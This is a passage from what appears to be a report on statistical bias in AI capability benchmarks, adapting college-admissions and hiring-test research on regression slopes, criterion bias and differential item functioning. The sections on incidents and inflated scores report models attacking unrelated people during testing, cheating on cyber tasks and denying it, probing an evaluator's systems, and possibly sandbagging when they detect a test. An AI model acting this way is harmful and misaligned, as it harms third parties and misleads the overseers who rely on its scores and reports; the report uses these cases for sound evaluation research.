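Related models provide even less information. Suppose that a class of 15 reasoning models consists of five from each of three developers, and that the prediction errors of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 15 models provide about as much information as 5 unrelated ones. Ordinary regression software treats them as 15 unrelated models, so it understates the uncertainty, and one developer's success can be mistaken for a property of all reasoning models.

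A result of "no significant slope difference" from such a sample is very little evidence that the slopes are the same. The evaluator should report the range of slope differences consistent with the data, which will often include both zero and differences large enough to matter.

### The dispute over the regression test

By 2010, researchers on hiring tests largely agreed that regression slopes rarely differed between ethnic groups, and that when intercepts differed, the tests overpredicted minority workers' performance. Aguinis and colleagues argued that flaws in the regression test used to detect these differences could have produced this whole pattern. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples, varying the sample size, reliability, range restriction and other conditions.

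Intercept effects in the samples were, on average, 69 percent larger than the true ones. When neither intercepts nor slopes differed, the analysis still found an intercept difference 9 percent of the time. In simulations with true slope differences, the analysis detected them only 56 percent of the time, though they accounted for an average of 6.8 percent of the variance in outcomes. Slope differences also appeared less than a sixth of their true size in the samples.

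Aguinis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation shows only what could have happened in forty years of studies. Its design also favors their argument, because whenever they built in an intercept difference, they also built in a slope difference that accounted for the same share of the variance. Some of the 69 percent exaggeration therefore probably comes from slope differences that the older consensus considered rare.

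Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied with data on more than 475,000 students. They used SAT scores and high-school grades to predict first-year college grades and corrected for statistical artefacts. Intercept differences explained 0.4 to 3.2 percent of the variance in grades and slope differences explained 0.1 to 1.3 percent, depending on the groups and corrections. As in earlier studies, the predictions were consistently too high for Black and Hispanic students and too low for women.

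Mattern and Patterson call these differences minimal, but a small share of the variance can mean a large error for a small group. Suppose one model in 20 belongs to a class that does 12 points better than other models with the same scores. With the spread of scores and outcomes used in the power calculation and a slope of 0.8, class membership would account for only about 4 percent of the variance. An evaluator should therefore also look at the gap in points.

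In the second reply, *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, Berry and Zhao (2015) addressed the noise directly. They avoided the disputed intercept test by calculating the gap between the lines from combined results of earlier studies, after correcting those results for artefacts. Cognitive ability tests still typically overpredicted African Americans' job performance, whether or not the slopes differed. This is good evidence that noise does not explain all of the overprediction, though it depends on the corrections being right.

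Dahlke and Sackett then disputed the 2016 finding by Aguinis and colleagues that the differences vary considerably between colleges. They used standardized measures of the size of the differences and concluded that the familiar trends by race and ethnicity do generalize. The College Board funded their research, and Sackett has worked for it as a consultant.

In a study first published in 2023, Aguinis and Culpepper reanalysed the same data to find which equation would best predict new students' grades. The equation with separate intercepts and slopes for each group did best by the Akaike criterion in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 of Hispanic and white students. Each comparison covered one year's entrants at one college.

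That unanimity is hard to reconcile with the 2010 simulation, in which tests on samples of up to 1,000 often failed to detect slope differences. Each comparison included only about 120 Black students on average. The Akaike criterion is more lenient than a conventional significance test, but it should still select the simpler equation in many small samples if slope differences are as modest as Mattern and Patterson found. It also ranks the equations without measuring the size of the slope differences.

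Neither side has refuted the claims that noise in a test creates false intercept differences when groups' averages differ and that small samples miss slope differences. The dispute is about how much these problems matter in real data. If researchers with data on hundreds of thousands of students still disagree about slopes, an evaluator with 30 models has no basis for claiming that two classes of models have equal slopes.

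### Checks that separate an artefact from real bias

An evaluator can start by calculating how large a gap noise alone would produce. The true slope b is unknown, but the observed slope is br, so the false gap is

observed slope × (1 − r)/r × difference in average scores

In the first example, this is 0.6 × (0.25/0.75) × 20 = 4 points, as before. To estimate r, the evaluator can test each model twice on different sets of comparable tasks and correlate the two results within each class. If the observed gap is no larger than the calculated one, it provides no evidence that the test understated the class's capability.

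Repeating the test is a more direct check, and it is far easier for an AI evaluator than for a college. Averaging several independent results raises reliability and shrinks the false gap, but it does not remove a gap caused by the test conditions. The table uses the same example to compare a fair test with one that takes 5 points off every score in the stronger class.

| Results averaged per model | Reliability | Gap if the test is fair | Gap if the test takes 5 points off |
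|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

With more results, the gap on the fair test approaches zero, while the gap on the other test approaches 4 points, which is the 5 lost points times the true slope of 0.8. The repeats need fresh tasks, because rerunning the same tasks removes the luck of individual runs but not the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains.

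Another useful check is to reverse the regression and predict scores from outcomes. Borsboom and colleagues, citing Birnbaum, point out that the same data can then suggest the opposite bias. In the example, suppose that outcomes also have a standard deviation of 10 within each class. Among models that do equally well in deployment, those from the stronger class then score 10.4 points higher on average. Noise on a fair test produces this kind of contradiction, in which one regression suggests that the test underrates the stronger class and the other suggests that it overrates it.

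If both regressions suggest that the test underrates the class, the case for real bias is stronger. The women's result meets this condition, since women score lower on the SAT than men but earn higher grades. But disagreement between the regressions does not prove that the test is fair. In the example, bias would have to lower the stronger class's scores by more than 10.4 points before both regressions agreed.

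Reversing the regression does not detect omitted predictors. If one class gets easier jobs, its outcomes will be high relative to its scores, so the test will wrongly appear to underrate that class in both regressions. The evaluator has to record the likely influences on outcomes, add them to the equation and see whether the gap shrinks. For range restriction, the evaluator should ask developers how they chose which models to release, and avoid extending either class's regression line beyond the scores that class covers.

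Aguinis and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power before collecting any data, taking into account the total sample size, the size of each group, the reliability of the measures and any range restriction. If the calculation shows that a test on the available models could not detect a slope difference large enough to matter, the evaluator is better off testing the suspected cause directly, by changing the token cap or harness and checking whether the class's scores rise more than other models' do.

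## Measuring deployment well enough to correct a test against it

Raising a test's token cap may show that a class of models can score higher, but it doesn't show that the new score better predicts how well those models work for customers. Only deployment outcomes can show that, and measurements of those outcomes can also be wrong. One such error, criterion bias, occurs when the outcome measure is too high or too low for one group for reasons unrelated to the performance it should represent.

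Let Y be a model's real performance on a standard mix of jobs, and let d be the error that the outcome measure adds for the model's class, so that the recorded outcome is Y + d. If d is the same for every class, the common line shifts and nothing else changes. If it differs, the recorded gap between models of classes A and B with equal scores is

true gap + (d_B − d_A)

Suppose the test is fair, but class B's customers bring easier jobs, which add 8 points to its outcomes. The test will appear to underpredict class B by 8 points relative to class A. If the regression lines have a slope of 0.8, an evaluator who trusted this result would add 10 points to every class B score, making a fair test inaccurate. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because the regression shows no gap if the test does underpredict class B by 8 points but class B's customers bring harder jobs that lower its outcomes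 by 8 points.

Random error in the outcomes does less damage than criterion bias. Unlike random error in test scores, it doesn't bias the lines, and an evaluator can reduce its effect by collecting more data of the same kind, which will not remove criterion bias.

### Lenient courses and women's grades

SAT researchers have studied criterion bias for decades. A grade average counts an A in a lenient course the same as an A in a strict one. If women more often choose lenient courses, their averages will be higher than those of equally able men, and the SAT will seem to underpredict their performance even if the test is fair.

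In *Sex Differences in SAT Predictions of College Grades* (1991), Stricker, Rock and Burton, who worked with the Educational Testing Service (ETS), tested this explanation on an entire freshman class at a large state university. The SAT slightly underpredicted women's grades. Adjusting each student's average for the grading standards of individual courses did not change the underprediction, but controlling for differences in academic preparation, studiousness and attitudes to mathematics reduced or nearly eliminated it.

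Other studies from the period found that grading mattered more. Pennock-Roman (1994), in *College Major and Gender Differences in the Prediction of College Grades*, cites recent research in which adjusting for courses' grading standards substantially reduced the differences between men and women. Pennock-Roman tried a simpler adjustment based on students' majors. Separate regressions for men and women predict freshman grades from high-school grades and SAT scores, and students' deviations from these predictions are used to measure how leniently each major grades. With a single regression, a major with many women could look lenient merely because women tend to exceed the common prediction.

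After this adjustment, modest differences between men and women remained, and some were statistically significant. The method may also adjust too much. A major that attracts unusually hard-working students will look lenient because its students earn better grades than their records predict.

The remaining evidence is harder to interpret. *An investigation of ethnic and gender intercept bias in the SAT's prediction* both adjusted the grades and added other predictors. Together, these changes made the underprediction of women's grades statistically insignificant, so the result does not show how much the grading contributed. The same changes did not significantly reduce the overprediction of Mexican American students' grades. *The SAT as a Predictor of College Success* (Rask and Tiefenthaler, 2009) used 17 years of data from one selective college and replaced raw grades with each student's standing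 relative to others in the same course. It reports that women did about 0.17 grade points better than men with similar records, but does not make clear whether that figure comes from the adjusted grades.

Lenient grading therefore seems to explain part of the underprediction at some colleges and none at others. Effort may explain more. *Why Do Achievement Measures Underpredict Female Academic Performance?* (Mattern, Sanchez and Ndum, 2017) studied nearly 10,000 students who had taken the ACT, the SAT's main rival. Its prediction equation already included ACT scores and high-school grades. Adding a measure of academic discipline, meaning how much effort students put into schoolwork and how hard-working they consider themselves, reduced the intercept difference between women and men by 45 percent.

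Keiser, Sackett and colleagues also investigated conscientiousness and course choice in *Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict* (2016). An article about the study in The Psychologist, a British magazine, called it plausible that admissions tests do a reasonable job and that conscientiousness is only one of many other things college requires.

Whether diligence belongs in the criterion depends on what the prediction is for. A college that wants students who will do well in its courses should count it, but a researcher who wants to know how well students can reason should leave it out or give it less weight. Evaluators of AI models face a similar choice when customers may give higher ratings to a model that explains its work pleasantly. A pleasant explanation matters to a company choosing a customer-service model, but not to a government estimating how much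 damage a model could do.

### Standards that change over time

Changes in grading can also make a test seem to get worse. During the 1980s, the SAT's correlation with freshman grade averages fell. *Student Group Differences in Predicting College Grades* (Lewis, McCamley-Jenkins and Ramist, 1994) found that grades from different courses had become less comparable at the 38 colleges studied. The decline was 40 percent smaller when the SAT was used to predict grades in individual courses instead of the overall average. Switching to course grades also affected how the SAT compared with high-school records. The SAT predicted course grades at least as well in almost every category of course, although people generally assumed that high-school records were the better predictor of college performance.

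*Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, Sawyer's study of the ACT, found that changes in colleges' average grades over time biased predictions much more than differences between demographic groups did. A formula fitted to one year's students will underpredict everyone's grades the next year if professors start grading more generously.

This kind of drift is a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for colleges, though this is an inference. A general rise in grades affects both men and women because they attend college in the same years, but old and new models are often in use at different times. If customers learn to write better instructions between 2025 and 2026, the models released in 2026 will have better outcomes for that reason alone, and the test will seem to underpredict the new generation. An evaluator can measure the drift by giving an older model a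 random share of the current jobs. If the older model's success rate has risen by 6 points since the previous year, with no change to the model or harness, roughly that much of the new models' apparent advantage comes from the customers or the jobs.

### Success on users' own tasks

AI evaluators could measure deployment performance in several ways, and each can favor a class of models for reasons unrelated to capability. The explanations below of how this happens are mostly inferences from the college studies and simple arithmetic.

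The most direct measure is the share of real users' tasks that a model completes. Developers and the companies that build products on their models have records of what users asked and what the model did, but they often don't know whether the work succeeded, because a user who gives up may just close the window. A customer who runs the finished code knows more, but each customer sees only a small part of a model's work.

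The mix of tasks can be misleading if people give stronger models harder work. Suppose two models have the same test score, perhaps because a token cap stopped the newer one early. Customers give the older model mostly easy jobs and the newer model mostly hard ones:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy jobs | 80% | 90% |
| Success on hard jobs | 40% | 60% |
| Share of its jobs that are easy | 80% | 20% |
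| Overall success in the records | 72% | 66% |
| Success if half the jobs were easy | 60% | 75% |

The newer model is better at both kinds of job, but its overall success rate is 6 points lower. With the same mix of jobs, it does 15 points better than the older model despite their equal test scores, so the test underrates it. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the test overrates it.

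To standardize outcomes in this way, an evaluator has to sort the jobs by difficulty without using the models' success rates, for example by asking experts how long each job would take a person. The categories also have to be fairly narrow, because if customers give the newer model the hardest jobs in a broad category, the comparison will still be biased against it.

Human help can distort the results just as much. Suppose models from two classes each complete half of their jobs unaided. One class works alongside programmers, who fix half of the failures, while the other runs overnight unsupervised. The recorded success rates will be 75 and 50 percent. The evaluator should record what the model did before anyone stepped in, or at least how much time people spent on corrections.

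### Accepted code changes

For programming, an evaluator can count how many of a model's proposed changes a project accepts. This measures whether the code satisfied the project's maintainers, who also care about how readable it is and how easy it will be to change later. Many open-source projects publish their review records, though these do not always show which model wrote a change or how much a person edited it. Companies hold the review records for their private code.

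Acceptance rates depend on the reviewers as well as the models. A busy team may approve changes after a quick look, while a team that writes medical software may reject similar work. Small changes are easier to approve than large ones, so a class that people use for minor fixes will have a high acceptance rate. Reviewers can also reject correct code because they don't want the feature. Those who know which model wrote a change may trust it more if the model's developer is famous.

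Comparing changes within the same project removes some of these differences, as comparing students within a course does. The evaluator should also check what happens to code after it is accepted, since a team may later have to remove or rewrite it.

### Expert judgment and controlled trials

Experts can judge finished work without knowing who or what produced it. The evaluator chooses the tasks, so every class of models can get the same ones, and whoever pays for the study holds the data. Experts also notice faults that automatic tests miss. But they disagree with one another, and they may prefer a longer or more polished answer regardless of its substance. They may also recognize a model's writing style even when its name is hidden, and if they dislike the style of one developer's models, their marks will be biased against that class.

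A controlled trial with human users instead measures how much a model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign each participant to use a particular model or work without AI, then compare the results. Random assignment prevents people from choosing the stronger model for harder jobs. But participants may know some models better than others, so a class of models they already use at work may have an advantage.

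The result also depends on who takes part. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Novices or people working on unfamiliar code might have had a different result. The trial also used models from early 2025, which were much weaker than current ones.

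When METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought this probably made its estimate of AI's benefit too low. The problem is likely to get worse as models improve, because people become more reluctant to work without them. A trial that assigns each participant one of two models avoids this problem, provided participants are willing to use either.

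### Incidents

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can look at incidents in which a model has caused harm or tried to, since they cannot wait for customers to report success rates on cyberattacks. An incident shows that a model could perform an action at least once. Developers, victims and governments each hold part of the evidence and may have reasons to keep it private.

During UK AISI's own testing in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task by tampering with software they relied on, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes. The institute had given its agents internet access to give them the tools of a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that agents misused that access in a small number of runs. The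 institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran.

Incident counts therefore depend heavily on a model's opportunities to cause harm. The same model would have harmed nobody in a sealed environment, and the new controls should reduce incidents without making any model less capable. A popular model has more chances to cause an incident than a rarely used one, and incidents involving a well-monitored model are more likely to be detected. Dividing incidents by hours of use adjusts for popularity, but not for differences in safeguards or monitoring. A class with no recorded incidents may have had few opportunities to cause one.

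Incidents also depend on what a model is inclined to do. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other developers, although it was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. That difference is weak evidence of which model is the better hacker. Incidents can disprove a claim that a model lacks a capability, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many points to add to a class's score.

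### Scores that predict too much

Some comparisons with a better criterion show that test scores are too high. In a study METR reported in March 2026, open-source maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their code after a review. The study is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about the limits of the models.

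If maintainers reject half of every class's passing solutions, the common line accounts for the loss, but the rejection rate might differ between classes. Suppose two models each pass 60 percent of the tests, and maintainers accept half of the first model's passing solutions and three quarters of the second's. Their overall acceptance rates are then 30 and 45 percent. The test overstates how much acceptable code both models write, but it underpredicts the second by 15 points relative to the first.

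Cheating can inflate scores too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some. In one case, a setup error made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

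Cheating raises a score only if it works and the grader accepts the result. A model that finds the answer in the test's own files cannot do the same in a customer's project, where no such file exists. In a hacking test, cheating is harder to distinguish from real capability, since an unintended way into a system may be what a real attacker would look for.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a token cap takes 10 points off a class's score and cheating adds 10, the score may predict deployment correctly by accident. An evaluator who raises the cap without catching the cheating will make the prediction worse.

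A model may also act differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) warns that models with this ability may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on capability tests. A class of models that did so would look underpredicted in a regression, and a larger token budget would not help. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A year earlier, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave figures of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some experimental models, though these may not be comparable. The 96 percent figure comes from tests of conduct rather than capability, and a model that suspects a test may not underperform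 on it. Models can also misjudge whether a situation is real. In AISI's reconstructions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned without good grounds that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation.

### Why another benchmark cannot stand in for deployment

Deployment data are scarce, so an evaluator might check one benchmark against others instead. Recent studies show that benchmarks predict one another well. *One Capability or Many* used a leaderboard from July 2026 with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of several tools in sequence. The complete data covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

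The study looked for factors, which are hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In a three-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variance. The study also predicted models' scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 scores explained 77 percent of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81 percent with the statistical methods that fitted best, but the simple average did better with another family of methods. Each prediction drew on the other three work-related benchmarks, so predicting all four from the remaining eight would have been a harder test.

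*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight that were too easy or too sensitive to formatting. Model rankings from benchmarks that claim to measure reasoning resembled those from knowledge benchmarks about as much as they resembled one another. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression that included both. When the regression distinguished only between benchmarks graded by another language model and all the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted agreement.

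These correlations would not reveal a test condition that lowers one class's scores on every benchmark. The leaderboard in *One Capability or Many* runs every model in a single harness. Suppose this harness takes 15 points off every score in one class and doesn't affect the others. A model in that class scores 55 on two benchmarks when it would otherwise score 70 on both. An unaffected model might also score 55 on both. Each benchmark predicts the other perfectly for both classes, so comparing regression lines would show no underprediction. But if customers use a better harness, the first model will do as well as an unaffected model that scores 70.

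Measuring deployment the same way as the benchmark causes a similar problem. If a company uses a language model to grade its deployed models' work, the grades may correlate well with scores on a benchmark that also uses a language model as grader, partly because both graders rate the same kind of answer highly. The company could mistake this correlation for evidence that the benchmark predicts useful work. Having people check a random sample of the grades would help show whether it does.

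Benchmarks also agree partly because newer models are better at most things. In *One Capability or Many*, release date alone explained about half of the variance in the main factor. This trend is little help to a buyer, who usually chooses between models released at about the same time. The study also leaves open whether benchmark scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

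## Finding the tasks that work differently for a class

An evaluator who lacks good data on deployment outcomes can still check the test itself for faults. Testers call each question or task an item, and for decades they have checked whether some items are harder for one group than for equally able members of another. This check requires only a record of which models solved which tasks.

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models of equal ability but different classes have different chances of solving it. A lower success rate alone is not DIF, because a class of models that is weak at programming will solve fewer programming tasks, and a good test should show that. The suspicious tasks are those on which the class does worse than equally able models from other classes.

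### Comparing models with the same total score

A standard check is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which statisticians devised for medical studies and ETS adopted for its tests. The evaluator groups models by total score, used as the measure of ability, and at each score counts how many models in each class solved the task and how many failed.

Suppose 50 models in a reference class and 50 in the class under study all have the same total score. On one task, 40 of the reference models and 30 of the models under study succeed. The odds of success are 40 to 10, or 4, in the reference class and 30 to 20, or 1.5, in the class under study. The odds ratio is 4 / 1.5 = 2.67, whereas a task without DIF would have a ratio of about 1.

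The evaluator then pools the tables for all score levels:

α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

At score level k, Aₖ and Bₖ are the numbers of reference models that solved and failed the task, Cₖ and Dₖ are the same numbers for the class under study, and Nₖ is the total. With two more score levels, the example might look like this:

| Total score | Reference class: solved / failed | Class under study: solved / failed | Odds ratio |
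|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 / 26 | 13 / 37 | 2.63 |
| Middle | 40 / 10 | 30 / 20 | 2.67 |
| High | 46 / 4 | 40 / 10 | 2.88 |

The pooled ratio is 21.48 / 7.98 = 2.69. ETS converts such ratios to its delta scale by multiplying the natural logarithm by −2.35. The middle table and the pooled result both come to about −2.3, and the minus sign means the task is harder for the class under study. ETS calls DIF large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The middle table alone meets only the first condition, because its standard error is about 1.1. Pooling reduces the standard error to about 0.7, so the pooled result meets both conditions.

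Few evaluators have 300 models, and running the same models repeatedly doesn't make up for having fewer. With 10 models per class at a single score level and the same success rates, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, as large as the effect. An evaluator who checks 100 sound tasks at the 5 percent significance level should also expect about five false alarms.

### The item-response version

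A total score counts easy and hard tasks alike. Item response theory instead estimates each model's ability together with the properties of each task. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fit three versions of it to language models' answers. In the fullest version, the probability that a model solves a task is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

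Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The discrimination a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model succeeds by guessing. The simplest version sets c to 0 and a to 1.

A task shows DIF if two classes need different values of a, b or c. In the simplest case, a difficulty 0.98 higher for one class reproduces the middle row of the table, with success rates of 80 and 60 percent at the same ability. If a differs, the two curves can cross, so the task favors one class among weak models and the other among strong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss this kind of DIF because the opposite effects may cancel in the pooled ratio.

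A task that shows differential item functioning (DIF) is not necessarily faulty. If a coding benchmark includes a few chemistry problems, models from a class with more chemistry training will do better on them than other models with the same overall score. The evaluator should keep those problems only if the test is supposed to measure chemistry. A faulty task, such as one whose grader rejects a class's usual answer format, can produce the same statistics, so somebody has to read the task and the transcripts to find the cause.

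### Handicaps that affect every task

The method can't detect underprediction that affects every task equally, because it matches models by their scores on the same test. Suppose a harness makes every task 0.98 logits harder for one class. A model that should solve 80 percent of medium tasks now solves 60 percent, and its total score falls too. The evaluator therefore compares it with weaker reference models, which also solve about 60 percent of those tasks. The odds ratios are all close to 1, so the method flags none of the tasks.

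The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so adding 0.98 to every task's difficulty for a class gives the same predictions as subtracting 0.98 from the ability of every model in that class. No amount of data from that one test can distinguish the two. DIF analysis can therefore find broken tasks, but not a general elicitation gap. The interaction residual can reveal such a gap because it compares the same model in several harnesses.

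If the handicap affects only some tasks, the method finds only part of it. Suppose a token cap makes the longest quarter of the tasks 1 unit harder for a class. The class's estimated ability falls by roughly 0.25, so the long tasks look only 0.75 too hard and the rest look 0.25 too easy. Testers correct this by purification, which means removing the suspicious tasks from the matching score, estimating ability again and repeating. Once the long tasks are out of the matching score, they show the full 1-unit effect.

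Purification can go wrong if the cap affects most of the test. If three quarters of the tasks are affected, those tasks look 0.25 too hard and the unaffected quarter looks 0.75 too easy. The evaluator would then discard the only sound tasks. To avoid this, the evaluator needs outside evidence of which tasks are unaffected, such as records showing that every model finished them with tokens to spare. This example is an inference from the algebra, but the general problem is well known. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that observed scores alone cannot, in general, establish whether a test is biased. Their conclusion covers comparisons of regression lines as well as DIF.

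### Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

A test has measurement invariance if the distribution of scores at any given level of ability is the same in every class:

P(X | θ, class) = P(X | θ)

Such a test still won't usually predict deployment equally well for every class, because measurement error gives the class with higher average ability a higher regression line. The classes have the same line only if the test has no measurement error, the ability has no effect on the outcome, or the classes have the same average ability.

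Equal slopes require another condition. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, summarizes his proofs for tests and outcomes that reflect a single ability and have linear relationships. If the test and the outcome both measure that ability in the same way in two groups, the slopes are equal only when ability varies equally widely in both groups. Apart from a few special cases, then, a test can have both properties only if the classes have the same average ability and the same spread, which is almost never true of old and new models.

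An evaluator therefore has to decide which property matters more. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance, partly because regression results depend on which outcome a researcher chooses and when they measure it. That definition seems right for a government that wants to know what a model can do. A buyer cares more about accurate predictions of how a model will perform in deployment.

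Borsboom and colleagues prove that equal error rates also conflict with measurement invariance. In their example, every member of two groups is good enough to pass. In the weaker group, 80 percent are one unit above the required ability and 20 percent are two units above it. In the stronger group, these shares are reversed. The test wrongly fails 16 percent of people at the lower level and 2 percent at the higher level, regardless of group, so it fails 13 percent of the weaker group and 5 percent of the stronger one. A test for dangerous capabilities could likewise miss a larger share of the dangerous models in a weaker class while treating equally able models alike. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects a reversed pair of inequalities in the original proof for groups with different spreads and extends the result beyond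 normal distributions.

Fair tests can produce unequal regression lines, so researchers need a way to tell when unequal lines indicate biased measurement. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) provides one for groups with equal slopes. If the measurement is fair, the group with more ability must have the higher line in both the ordinary and the reversed regression. Olivera Aguilar reports that only one of Millsap's four real datasets fit this model of fair measurement.

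Olivera Aguilar's simulations show that the formal test of the model is nearly useless with one predictor. When the measurement was biased, the test rejected the model only about 5 percent of the time, even with samples of 20,000, which is as often as it rejects a correct model. The software often made the model fit despite the bias by estimating a negative error variance, which is impossible. Olivera Aguilar suggests treating such an estimate as a warning sign in samples of at least 500. The test had more power with two predictors. An evaluator with a single benchmark and a single deployment outcome should therefore not take a good fit as evidence of fair measurement.

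Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, tested the SAT for both kinds of bias together, using data from 176 colleges. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the mathematics section than white students with the same level of the common factor, the ability that the measures in the analysis share. Yet in regressions, the SAT usually overpredicts Black students' grades. The size of the measurement gap depends on the other measures being fair, but the result suggests that a test can understate a class of models' ability even if a regression shows no underprediction.

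### The Golden Rule settlement

Comparing equally able test takers is essential, as ETS learned from a lawsuit over a licensing exam for insurance agents. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black plaintiffs argued that the exam, which ETS wrote and Illinois used, discriminated against Black applicants. The parties settled in November 1984, after eight years, and Toch (1984) reported the terms in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*. ETS would sort the questions into two groups and build new exams from the preferred group as long as it had enough questions there. A question belonged in the preferred group if at least 40 percent of Black test takers, of white test takers and of all test takers answered it correctly, and if the success rates of Black and white test takers differed by less than 15 percentage points.

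The rule compares success rates without matching for ability. Suppose every model in one class has an ability of 1, and every model in another has an ability of 0. In the simplest item-response version, three tasks would give these results:

| Task | Stronger class | Weaker class | Gap in points | Preferred under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, no DIF | 73% | 50% | 23 | No |
| Easy, no DIF | 95% | 88% | 7 | Yes |
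| Easy, 1 unit harder for the weaker class | 98% | 88% | 10 | Yes |

The rule rejects a fair task because the task separates the classes well, and it accepts a biased task because nearly every model solves it. Among equally able models, the biased task has an odds ratio of 2.7, about the same as the large DIF in the earlier example. An evaluator who applied the rule to old and new models would tend to remove the tasks that best show progress.

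ETS's general counsel objected at the time that inferring bias from different success rates was "an unwarranted inferential leap". Education Week (1985) reported that legislators in five states had still introduced bills based on the idea. In 1987, ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, called the settlement a mistake. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the procedure to SAT questions and found that it failed to detect biased items and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

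Two of the company's lawyers and a psychologist who had advised it continued to defend the settlement in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989). They argued that existing methods had not eliminated or much reduced racial differences in scores, and they wanted test makers to choose the questions with the smallest gaps within each content area. They had some reason to distrust the existing methods, since a DIF analysis cannot detect a bias that affects every question, but choosing questions with small gaps doesn't detect such a bias either. Their proposal makes more sense as a way to stop an exam from excluding people unnecessarily, a concern that does not apply to models.

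### What studies of language models have found

The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* described work on DIF across model families as "still nascent". The HarmBench study, for example, had enough models to compare only two developers.

*RankLLM* (2026) looked for questions that mainly one family of models gets wrong. Across 30 models and 35,550 questions, it found only 246 (0.69 percent), none of them among the 1,000 hardest. This suggests that extreme blind spots are rare, but the study did not match models by ability, and its strict definition would miss most ordinary DIF.

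The most thorough study so far, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026), analyzed five older benchmarks, each with between 1,823 and 5,000 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Most benchmarks draw on several skills, so a single ability score could make a real difference in skills look like DIF. Zheng and Yang therefore estimated each model's abilities along many dimensions, without using the family labels, and then measured how far each family's results on each question still differed from what those abilities predicted.

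They kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and checked whether the models' ranking changed. To avoid choosing questions that fit the models being ranked, they split the models into two groups by owner and used one group to choose the questions for scoring the other. They also drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and mix for comparison, because any shorter test changes some rankings by chance.

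Overall rankings barely changed. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of comparisons between models from different families reversed. But reversals were common among pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other:

| Benchmark | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
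| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Differences between families don't explain all of the extra reversals. On the four benchmarks with an excess, close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than with random questions. The excess for pairs from different families was 7 to 18 points larger. Adjusting for ability with a different statistical method reduced the excess from a range of 16.9 to 28.6 points to a range of 7.5 to 23.1.

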